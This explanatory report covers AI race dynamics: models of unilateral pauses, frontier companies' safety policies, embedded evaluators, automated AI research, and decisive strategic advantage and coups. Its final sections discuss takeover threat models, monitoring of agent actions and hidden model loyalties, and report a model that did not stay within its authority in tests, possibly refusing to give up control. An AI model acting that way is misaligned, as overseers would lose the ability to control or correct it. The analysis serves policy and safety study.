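These conditions produce four possible outcomes, which Roussel and colleagues call worlds. In Safe Harmony both states pause, and in Preemption both race. In Trust, each state pauses if it is sure the other will, and otherwise races. In Subversion the leader pauses and the follower sprints. The table applies the formulas with *W* at 1 and σ at 0.1, one of the settings in the preprint.

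| Cost of losing control (*C*) | States evenly matched | Leader has a 90% chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Both race | Both race |
| 1.5 | Both race | The leader pauses and the follower races |
| 5 | Both pause or both race, depending on trust | Both pause |
| 10 | Both pause | Both pause |

The second row is the closest to a developer that stops alone. The leader's chance of winning falls from 90% to about 67%, but the leader still prefers this to racing. The follower wins the other 33% of the time and loses control in 15% of those cases, so the overall chance of catastrophe is about 5%, compared with 15% if both had raced. In this model, stopping can therefore be worthwhile for the leader even if it knows nobody will join it.

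The results are sensitive to the inputs. With evenly matched states, a mutual pause becomes possible when *C* reaches about 1.6. Lowering the winner's advantage to 0.7 halves that threshold to 0.8, and doubling the uncertainty lowers it almost as much. If racing carried a 5% risk instead of 15%, the threshold would rise to 2.9. Roussel and colleagues base the 15% on surveys of AI researchers, who disagree widely about the risk.

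Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to superintelligence is, in general, a trust dilemma. Each side would rather cooperate if the other does, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma each gains by racing whatever the other does. A believable promise to stop if the other side stops could therefore bring both to a halt. Such a promise is much weaker when there are more competitors. Tech Trenches describes Anthropic's first slowdown pledge as one that would never have to be kept, because it applied only if every rival did the same.

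Some experimental evidence supports the idea of the sprinting follower. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), anonymous pairs of people played rival companies for at least five rounds, choosing between safe and unsafe development in each. The player who had taken the most steps by the end won. Falling behind made players more likely to choose unsafe development. The game is weak evidence about how a real board would act, because a board also has lawyers, customers and a reputation to consider.

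Roussel and colleagues list several simplifications in their model. The states choose only once, although a real race would give them many chances to stop or restart, and they cannot continue at a slower, safer pace. They know who is ahead, their internal politics play no part, and the race ends as soon as one of them succeeds. The model also has only two players, and the researchers expect that adding more would leave less room for a pause. This matters for companies because at least four American ones are near the frontier.

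The model also assumes that a pause makes the eventual winner completely safe. A six-week delay does not, so a real developer would give up part of its lead for a smaller reduction in risk than the model assumes. The researchers don't claim to predict a pause. Their plain-language account, Moral Weights' *The Selfish Moratorium*, says that problems of trust and verification could prevent one even when it would benefit both states.

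### The pledge that Anthropic withdrew

Anthropic once promised to stop if necessary, regardless of what its rivals did. Its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each required. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company would pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Anthropic wrote that its system of levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" then, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

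Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Transformer reported in *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaces the fixed trigger with a safety roadmap, regular risk reports and outside review of those reports.

Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead" (Semafor, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*).

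This argument is strongest against a stop that outlasts the developer's lead. In the example above, the cautious developer remains nine weeks ahead after its stop, so it still sets the pace. But the old pledge had no time limit, so if the safeguards had taken a year to build, Anthropic would have had to either let several competitors pass it or break the pledge.

Many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely still thought it had broken its word, according to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* by Zvi (the blogger thezvi, who also reviewed Amodei's November essay). Some concluded that no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything. Many of these outsiders now expected Anthropic to make some effort on safety, but not enough to interfere much with its business plans.

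The company's later conduct doesn't fit that prediction very well. Nine months after withdrawing the pledge, Anthropic postponed a pretraining run, although no known written rule required this. Its products kept improving during the delay, so Anthropic has not yet shown that it would accept a stop that lost it many customers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei rejects a pause in AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable" but still makes one broad promise, that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Zvi objects that Amodei doesn't explain how he would find that out.

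It is also hard to hold Anthropic to the new policy, which had already reached version 3.4 by 8 July. A developer that judges whether it has crossed its own threshold can decide that it has not. According to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote in November that, on her reading, Anthropic had crossed the policy's threshold for a "dramatic acceleration" of research. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company would publish its own analysis of where it stood.

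### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's policies

Neither of Anthropic's main competitors has promised to stop regardless of what others do. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company lower its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, and would have to disclose the adjustment publicly.

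OpenAI is rewriting its Preparedness Framework, much of which dates from 2023, because its models are approaching or crossing the framework's thresholds, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The new version may be stricter about training. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. Under such a rule, a run would stop by default until someone made the case for continuing. OpenAI says it is working towards full safety cases, of the kind used in aviation or nuclear power, but it has not said who could reject one.

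Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm without extra protection. Under the framework's 2025 versions, the company reviews a safety case before it releases a model that has reached one of these levels, and does a similar review for some large internal deployments. But the February 2025 version says the company's adoption of these measures may depend on whether other organisations adopt similar ones. According to Semafor, Google DeepMind's chief executive has also suggested that no AI company can slow down alone without regulation.

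All three companies have therefore reserved the right to be less cautious if their competitors are. This is reasonable for a company that fears a careless rival will overtake it, but it means that one careless developer could give all three a reason to relax their rules. The companies therefore need some way to reassure each other.

### What embedded evaluators can see

Amodei proposes embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company with nearly the same access as an employee. In his September essay, he called them the key to verifying any commitment on pacing and compared them to supervisors who work alongside a bank's staff. Anthropic immediately committed to the idea, and OpenAI said it would do the same.

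On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had office space, company hardware and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, they cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices, but it can require narrow redactions. METR may criticise those redactions in public as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed.

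Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is in the lowest of three tiers, where assessors do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Reuters had reported days earlier that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared losing trade secrets.

Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic withholds the architecture partly because evaluators may also work for its competitors, though it may share details when there is a strong reason. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the embedded team's work. Zvi concludes that the companies are doing something useful but have not provided the full employee-like access they promised.

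Staffing may be a bigger problem than secrecy. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag. Large banks have teams of resident examiners and decades of established procedure. Krell expects six people to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, and to miss problems in the areas they never reach. But six people could probably check one pretraining delay, which is a far smaller job than auditing the whole company.

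An outside assessor with good access can correct a company's account of itself and publish the correction, as METR did in a separate review of how fast Anthropic's research is accelerating. METR had access to internal data from 12 August to 29 October, including results from unreleased models. It found that Anthropic's public risk report of August "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

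But Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful, so the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than METR would like. McCandlish accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check. He said that publishing the causes of the acceleration would give competitors "a roadmap for others to go faster", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

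An evaluator could publish whether a company has started pretraining without giving away any methods, and this would reveal much less than explaining why the company's research is speeding up. That would help a rival that was willing to stop if others did, but it would not help with a developer that admitted no evaluators. None of these arrangements gives METR the power to order a stop or to keep one going. The companies choose who evaluates them, so they can decline to invite a strict evaluator back.

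### Antitrust law

The companies could agree to stop together, which would put them in the last row of the first table, but US antitrust law makes this risky. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to delay new products looks much like one between manufacturers to limit supply. Executives who join a criminal cartel can go to prison for up to ten years, and customers can sue for three times their losses. A company that stops by itself, as Anthropic did, doesn't run this risk because it has made no agreement.

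A safety motive may not protect an agreement between competitors from antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had stopped its members from competing on price. The engineers argued that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings, but the court rejected a defence that treated competition itself as the danger. AI companies could argue that a shared safety standard, unlike a ban on price competition, leaves them free to compete in every other way. That argument would be harder to make for an agreement that nobody will train a new model before a fixed date.

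Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging, and will require government support". Congress could exempt safety agreements, or impose the limits itself, so that companies would be obeying a law instead of making a deal. The Justice Department can also tell companies in advance that it doesn't intend to challenge a plan, but customers could still sue.

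Companies can publish information without an agreement between them. On 30 November, OpenAI released figures on its models' progress over time, although they were competitively sensitive, and called for shared standards so that cautious developers would not be at a disadvantage. A rival might learn from such figures that OpenAI had slowed down, but only afterwards and only if it believed them.

### Employees and shareholders

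*Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter from employees of AI companies, calls for a slower pace, and Amodei linked to it when he set out his own plan. Staff can influence a stop in ways outsiders can't, because they know whether the company has really stopped and are hard to replace. Amodei says he asks new recruits who chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down why, and that those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice. If researchers preferred employers that stopped when they had promised to, stopping would put a developer at less of a disadvantage, because the developer would lose time but gain staff.

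This works best for a company people already want to join, which usually means one near the front. Amodei admits that being ahead gives a company more influence over the others but also speeds up the whole field. Employees who own shares may also have mixed feelings about a long stop.

Outside shareholders are a newer source of pressure on Anthropic. The company listed on 19 November and raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record. According to Tech Trenches, it had warned investors beforehand that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and reduce revenue. That warning makes it harder for shareholders to claim they were misled about the delay. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors can weigh a public purpose against shareholders' returns.

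Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9%, to $106.45, on the day Amodei drew attention to the delay. This does not show that investors reward caution, because the index company MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the close of trading that day, which forced many funds to buy the shares whatever they thought of the essay. Investors also had little to lose yet, because the delay had not affected the products on sale. They will have more reason to object if the delay continues past January and a competitor's next model starts to take Anthropic's customers.

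## How far can automated research speed up a project from within?

METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). If models keep taking over research, a project could speed up without hiring more researchers or buying more chips. Such a project would be harder to stop by treaty, regulation or sabotage.

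### How models help to build their successors

A researcher who wants to make training more efficient thinks of a change, writes code to test it, runs an experiment on a small model and decides what to try next based on the results. If the change works, the developer uses it in the next large model. Current models can do part of the work at each step. A better model makes fewer mistakes in the code, works for longer without help and chooses more useful experiments, so it contributes more to developing the next model.

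Research is easiest to automate where a computer can check the result. According to Business Standard, Anthropic said in October that Claude Mythos 5 had designed more efficient quantum circuits by proposing a design, getting a score from an automated evaluator and trying again, with no human input between rounds. A developer can use the same method to make training code run faster. Choosing a research direction is much harder to automate, because nobody can score the choice until the research is well under way.

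METR (2026) points out in a research note that some people apply the term "recursive self-improvement" to any feedback from models to research, while others reserve it for growth that keeps accelerating or needs no people. We can distinguish three levels of automation. With assistance, a person runs the project and gives the model pieces of the work, such as writing a function. With automation under human direction, the model does most of a task from a short instruction, and a person sets the goal and checks the outcome. In full recursive self-improvement, an AI system designs and develops its own successor without people. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, uses this last definition and says, "We are not there yet."

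*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) adds the condition that each system in a sequence must make the next improvement larger or achievable with fewer resources. One model helping to build a better one isn't enough to meet this condition.

### A simple growth model

Suppose AI systems do all of a project's research and the project gets no new chips. Software efficiency is the amount of useful work the project gets from each chip. When it doubles, the same chips can do twice as much research. But researchers find the easiest improvements first, so each further doubling takes more effort.

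The parameter *r* describes the balance between these effects. If the total research effort so far doubles, efficiency goes through *r* doublings. One doubling of efficiency therefore requires the total effort to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*). Meanwhile, the pace of research has doubled. Dividing the second factor by the first shows that each doubling of efficiency multiplies its growth rate by

2 / 2^(1/*r*) = 2^((*r* − 1)/*r*).

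With each doubling, the growth rate rises by a factor of about 1.41 if *r* is 2 and halves if *r* is 0.5. The first doubling in the table takes four months, roughly twice the historical pace.

| Doubling of efficiency | *r* = 2 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 months | 4 months | 4 months |
| Second | 2.8 months | 4 months | 8 months |
| Third | 2 months | 4 months | 16 months |
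| Fourth | 1.4 months | 4 months | 32 months |
| Fifth | 1 month | 4 months | 64 months |
| Total for a 32-fold gain | 11 months | 20 months | 10 years |

With *r* at 2, the formula reaches infinite efficiency in less than 14 months. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the nonprofit research group Forethought doubts that anyone in the field expects this, and argues that the model would stop matching reality before then. It points to the generation time, which is the time needed to go once around the loop. In the first column, the tenth doubling would take about five days, which is too short to train a large model and put it to work on research. If the generation time stopped shrinking, growth could still be extremely fast, but it would not become infinite.

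Progress can also be fast when *r* is below 1. *Unbundling the intelligence explosion* describes a calculation in which a project with an *r* of 0.7 still makes 3.5 years of progress in the first year after full automation, with no extra computing power. Full automation adds a lot of research labour at once, so progress jumps before diminishing returns slow it down. According to Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, Tom Davidson of Forethought thinks the biggest innovations might come from only a double-digit number of top human researchers, while a company could run thousands or millions of AI copies. A government could therefore face several years of progress in one year, even if the acceleration later died out.

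### The dispute over *r*

Nobody outside the companies has good data on *r*. One rough way to estimate it is to divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) assumes that both triple each year, which makes *r* equal to 1, the boundary between speeding up and slowing down.

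They also list estimates of efficiency growth that give very different values of *r*. If research effort triples each year, the lowest estimate, 1.5-fold growth for small-scale pretraining, gives an *r* of about 0.4. The highest, tenfold growth for all training methods together, gives 2.1. We therefore can't tell from the published evidence which column of the table is closer to the truth. Effort may also be growing faster than they assume, which would lower *r*. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. Ho and Whitfill use the same definition of *r* in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* and think that historical data won't settle the question.

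The model also leaves out the computing power needed for experiments. Running a million AI researchers would take up many of a fixed number of chips, and the researchers would have to share the rest to test their ideas. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* identifies hardware limits as a frequent objection to the idea. The limit may not slow progress much if good researchers can learn more from fewer or smaller experiments. But if every important idea needs a large test, most of the extra researchers will be waiting for chips. Cunningham and colleagues report that an attempt to estimate how well researchers can substitute for experiments was inconclusive.

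Some acceleration may also be temporary. Suppose two parts of training each use half of the compute, and AI cuts the compute needed for one of them by 90%. The total falls by 45%. Even if AI eliminated that part's compute entirely, the total could fall by only half until someone improved the other part. The same limit applies to staff time. At Anthropic, models produce so much code that human review has become the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

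### What the companies have measured

Most of the evidence on automation comes from the companies' own measurements, and the figures count quite different things.

| Figure | What it counts | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Over 80%, May 2026 | Share of the code merged at Anthropic that Claude wrote | Anthropic |
| 64%, April 2026 | How often Mythos Preview beat human researchers at AI research decisions | Anthropic |
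| 26%, August 2026 | Share of Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude "leads" | Anthropic |
| "Automated research intern", September 2026 | Well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days | OpenAI |
| 1.9 times the earlier rate, October 2026 | Growth in the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models | METR, using Anthropic's data |

The merged-code figure shows how much programming Anthropic has automated, but code is only part of research. Engineers there also merged about eight times as much code as in 2024, though Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that more lines of code don't necessarily mean more productivity. It also reports that Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, called Anthropic's June report a "bait and switch" because most of its evidence concerned faster programming under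 human oversight. Marcus is right that this differs from autonomous self-improvement, but assistance can still make a project much faster.

The 26% comes from a prototype index that uses Epoch AI's six-level scale, from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Claude "leads" when it completes most of a task from a high-level instruction under human supervision. The share of work Claude leads was below 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude at least collaborates in more than 90% of the work and operates fully autonomously in none of it. Anthropic based the index on Slack messages and other internal records, and says it used its own models to rate the work. An outside assessor might set a different line between collaborating and leading.

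OpenAI announced its "research intern" in *Research acceleration* in September 2026, based on its own measurements, and said that people still set its research priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed human intervention. This seems much closer to automation under human direction than to a system that could build its own successor. OpenAI's target for an automated researcher is March 2028.

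### Is the loop strong enough to sustain itself?

Cunningham and colleagues, most of them economists at American universities, studied whether AI progress could keep accelerating with no growth in human staff or computing power. Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration is that the product of three quantities is greater than 1: *r*, how much research effort increases when models become more capable, and how much capability increases when software becomes more efficient.

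Taking *r* as 1 and the third quantity as 6.5, they find that meeting the condition requires research effort to rise by at least 15% for each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to Opus 4.8 made its whole research effort 15% more productive.

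Cunningham and colleagues then estimate the actual increase from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said Claude made them about four times as productive, compared with roughly no benefit 16 points earlier. That is a compound gain of about 9% a point, so the loop was about 60% as strong as it would have to be. They think the fourfold figure is probably too high, but they expect the gain per point to be rising.

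The conclusion depends heavily on *r*. If software efficiency has been growing tenfold a year and *r* is 2.1, the threshold falls to about 7% and the same survey result would exceed it. In a newer survey in October, Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice the gain they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express. If the newer model scored about five points higher, that doubling would mean a 15% increase in output per point. But Infobae reported that METR considered these informal Slack polls very weak evidence, partly because faster individual work doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

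### Anthropic's estimate and METR's

In a public report in August, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read an unpublished version, which gave a central estimate only slightly under two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic considered that figure more likely too high than too low, but still called a total above two plausible. METR calculated from the report that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public wording was therefore literally defensible, but it gave readers little idea of how close to two Anthropic thought the speed-up was.

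METR's later estimate of the acceleration is 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers reduces the estimate to 1.4. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. If AI accounts for 80% of a rise in pace from 1 to 2, the pace without AI would have been about 1.2, so AI would have made progress roughly 1.7 times faster.

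Sceptics had reason to expect less acceleration. In May, Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to cause a large acceleration. In September, the technology writer Ramez Naam asked in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* why results on OpenAI's real research tasks looked flat. METR had benchmark scores that neither of them could use, from models that Anthropic had finished training between July and October but had not released. Zvi concedes that, with public models alone, one could still argue that there had been a single jump at Mythos and no change in the underlying rate.

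METR's finding is good evidence against the view that nothing has changed at Anthropic, but it doesn't answer Naam's point about OpenAI. The index also measures tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate progress on real research, and the earlier growth rate may have been unusually low. A doubled pace doesn't show that the loop can sustain itself, because Anthropic's staff and computing power were growing too. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident, because it had changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that METR's and Anthropic's researchers were both unsure how to interpret much of the evidence that Anthropic redacted.

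### Less time to respond

Suppose a government needs a year to notice a dangerous trend, agree on a response and carry it out. In that year, software efficiency would grow fourfold if *r* were 0.5 and about 64-fold if *r* were 2. Negotiating a treaty or passing a law would probably take longer. A foreign intelligence service might act sooner, but it would have to judge from a few months of evidence which path a rival was on.

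Forethought's essay also warns that models may become much more capable from one release to the next. People usually learn about a technology's dangers from moderately harmful failures. If a company goes from a weak model to a very powerful one with nothing in between, regulators miss that experience, and safety researchers have less time to study each generation. The capability gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind widens too, which could give the leader power over its competitors.

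Anthropic's index also supports MIRI's worry about a red line for sabotage, since the index rose from under 1% to 26% in six months with no obvious point at which to attack.

### Fewer outward signs

Satellite images can't distinguish automated research from work for customers. In August, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time on its most-used internal platform. Outsiders know this because Anthropic published the number. They learned about the models behind METR's estimate only in November, after training had ended.

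Automated research would also weaken one of the main checks in MIRI's draft treaty, which is to track and interview the few hundred people who matter most to frontier projects. If AI systems did most of the research, a small team could continue it without hiring anyone or attracting attention. A former researcher with access to a strong model and enough chips might become a serious concern.

Inside a company, however, automated research can leave a better record than human research. Anthropic says that a monitor checks every action its agents take on that platform, so an embedded evaluator could search the logs for banned work. The main difficulty is volume, since the agents made more than a billion decisions in August and only about 50 high-priority cases a week reached a human reviewer. An evaluator would need AI to read the rest and would have to trust its findings.

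*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes measures that could show automation without exposing research secrets. One is the share of research spending that goes to capital, such as computing, instead of labour. If this share rose quickly at a company, a regulator would have reason to look more closely. But the regulator would need a legal right to the figures, since the company's public accounts may not separate research from the cost of serving customers.

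### Less need for new chips

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) distinguishes the software feedback loop, in which AI improves AI software, from other loops in AI development, such as using AI to design better chips. The software loop is the hardest to stop with export controls or a ban on new data centres, because it can run on hardware a developer already has.

A limit on training compute could also lose its effect quickly. A law might forbid training runs above 10²⁵ operations but let a company use its existing models for research. To match a model that took 2 × 10²⁶ operations, the company would have to make training 20 times more efficient. If research were fully automated and the first doubling of efficiency took four months, this would take less than 11 months with *r* = 2, about 17 months with *r* = 1, and more than six years with *r* = 0.5. Regulators could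 lower the limit in time only if they knew how fast the company's methods were improving.

The limit might hold for longer than this calculation suggests. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that better training methods have helped large runs more than small ones. If that pattern continues, many of the new methods would do little for a company that could train only small models, and its progress would slow until it was allowed to use more computing power.

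Existing chips would also become more important to a project as it automated. Human researchers can keep working on ideas after an attack on their data centre, but AI researchers need chips to work at all. Sabotage that destroyed half of a fully automated project's computing power would remove much of its research labour along with its capacity for experiments, unless the owner could divert chips from serving customers.

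## Could one project use that speed to stop the others?

A project whose AI systems did most of its research might get far enough ahead to prevent anyone else from building a comparable model. For that to happen, automated research would first have to widen a small lead. The lead would then have to become a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority in technology and other resources to dominate the world completely. Finally, whoever controlled the project would have to use that advantage to stop its rivals.

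The term "decisive strategic advantage" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, as pimpale notes in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*. Bostrom had already written in *What is a Singleton?* (2005) that an organisation with a decisive lead in AI could use its technology to keep others from catching up. The result might be what he calls a singleton, a world with a single decision-making body at the highest level. That body could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or an AI system.

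### How a small lead could grow

In Bostrom's example, a project takes nine months to get from human-level AI to the point where the system contributes more to its own improvement than all outsiders do. It reaches superintelligence three months later. A rival follows the same path six months behind, so its system is still three months away from driving its own improvement when the leader reaches superintelligence. The leader is then far more capable than the rival and has six months to act before the rival reaches superintelligence too.

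The example assumes that research speeds up sharply near the end, which is uncertain, and that the rival learns little from the leader.

AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* argues that one project's lead can be decisive, despite the common objection that progress will probably be gradual, that ideas will spread between projects through trade and theft, and that weaker projects will form coalitions against the strongest. When everyone is advancing quickly, a few months can separate very different levels of capability, and a coalition would have to form within those months among companies or states that distrust one another.

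Copying is a more serious problem for the leader. A rival that stole the weights would have the leader's best model almost immediately. Ideas spread more slowly, but they would also help rivals catch up. Bostrom writes in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* that if all developers had the same algorithms, they would differ mainly in computing power and data. Automated research might help a project keep its secrets, because AI systems don't change employers, but a more capable model would also give rivals more reason to steal it.

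### From better research to power over rivals

For any proposed route to a decisive advantage, pimpale would ask what materials it needs, how long someone would have to control the AI, who could use it, and how others could counter it. A nuclear weapon requires enriched uranium or plutonium and a biological weapon requires a laboratory, but a cyberweapon requires only a computer. The leading project could plausibly develop new cyberweapons in six months, but it probably couldn't build and install a national missile defence in that time, however quickly its AI systems designed one.

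Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang distinguish two levels of military advantage. With "subnuclear dominance", a state could subdue its adversaries in many situations, but they could still retaliate with nuclear weapons. With a "strategic monopoly", it could also avoid nuclear retaliation, for example by locating every submarine and mobile launcher or by shooting down the missiles. A leading project would probably need something close to a strategic monopoly to force China or the United States to give up AI permanently. Most of the tools for that are physical, so the project would need factories and time as well as ideas.

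Grace's online discussion of Bostrom's chapter on decisive advantage, *Superintelligence 7* (2014), included the claim that a team with a $1 billion budget would have to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied that even that gain would give the team only a modest share of world output, and that a 1,000-fold gain would leave it smaller than the world's militaries.

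Frontier projects have grown a great deal since then. The world's governments spent about $2.7 trillion on their armed forces in 2024, about 54 times OpenAI's computing budget for 2026. A gain of that size would close the gap only if research could substitute for military equipment, and a company can't defend a data centre with research alone.

Christiano thought an economically dominant company was much more likely to have its assets seized by force than to take over the world. He made an exception for a rapid and unexpected jump in capability, which might give a company great power before anyone was prepared. Another participant replied that a project wouldn't have to outproduce the whole economy, because controlling a small but important part of it, such as the main armies, might be enough.

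The participants also disagreed about the Spanish conquest of Mexico and Peru. One cited it as proof that a few hundred people with better technology could defeat empires. Others pointed out that disease and large numbers of local allies helped the Spanish. If the conquest is the right comparison, an AI project might make up for its lack of soldiers by recruiting a government or an army. It would then depend on people who could refuse to help, at least until it no longer needed them.

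### Pivotal acts

The leading AI project might not need to dominate the world to stop its rivals, because it could target the chips they need. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, has used the destruction of all the world's GPUs, the chips most AI projects use, as an example of what he calls a pivotal act. In his example, quoted on the wiki page *Pivotal act*, an AI would design tiny self-replicating machines to melt the GPUs. He meant this as an indication of how powerful the AI would have to be, not as a plan.

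The post *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* traces the term to a 2015 definition on Arbital, a website for explanatory articles, which covers actions that would still make a large positive difference a billion years later. By this definition, a pivotal act doesn't have to coerce anyone. For example, a project might create digital copies of human researchers and run them thousands of times faster than people, giving them centuries of thinking time for safety research before any rival caught up.

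Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, objects to any institution planning such an act by itself. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he argues that being willing to carry one out has harmful side effects that might outweigh the benefits or prevent the act from happening. If competitors learned that a company planned to disable their chips, they would have reason to work faster, share less, and ask their governments for protection. Employees who disagreed with the plan might leave or leak it.

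Critch does want humanity to make a large change of course for safety, but he thinks many institutions should bring it about together, so that it doesn't depend on one person, company or AI system. A defender of pivotal acts could reply that a shared process might be too slow if a single careless project could cause a catastrophe. That would be a good reply if the leader already had a decisive advantage. At present, a company that planned a pivotal act would give its rivals months to react. If it hid the plan, very few people could notice a mistake in it.

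A commenter on *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* objects that the search for one decisive act replaces the messy problem of reducing the danger from AI with a tidier but harder one. The commenter challenges readers to name any pivotal act in the last three billion years.

One of the closest precedents is the period from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had atomic bombs. Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive strikes on the Soviet Union, but the American government didn't attack. In 1946 it proposed putting nuclear technology under international control, which Stalin rejected. In Grace's discussion, one participant thought the United States could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities. Another doubted it, because the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942. So even a four-year lead in the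 most destructive weapon in existence may not have been decisive. Superintelligence might help with many technologies at once, which would make a lead in it more powerful than having a few bombs.

### Attacks, disobedient systems and coups

As in MAIM, rivals would have a strong reason to attack before the project succeeded. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It held back, which suggests that states can do so even when a rival is about to gain a dangerous weapon. But China was still far weaker than the United States then, and a state that expected to lose everything would be more willing to risk an attack.

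The leader could reduce this danger by keeping its progress secret until rivals had no time to respond. But secrecy would also prevent outsiders from checking whether the system was safe, and the project would have to trust the system a great deal to use it to coerce rivals. The project would be asking its newest model, which nobody had studied for long, to hack foreign computers or to design or control weapons. In tests, GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably stay within its authority. A much more capable model with the same fault might stop the rival projects and then refuse to give up control.

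If the system did obey, a few people might have power that nobody could check. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought examine this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). In the past, anyone trying to seize a country needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who could make the attempt fail by refusing. AI systems that could do those jobs would remove this protection. A leader might replace staff with systems loyal to him personally. A developer might build a secret loyalty into a model that a government or army later used. Or a small group might have exclusive access to the best systems for hacking, planning and weapons design, and a long secret lead would make this easier for a company.

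The three researchers recommend clear rules against using AI to seize power, audits for hidden loyalties, and giving several independent parties access to the most capable systems. Shared access would make a coup harder but theft easier, since more people could leak the weights. Bostrom describes a similar conflict in his analysis of openness, where closer competition makes a small group less likely to control the future but may also leave a careful developer unable to pause.

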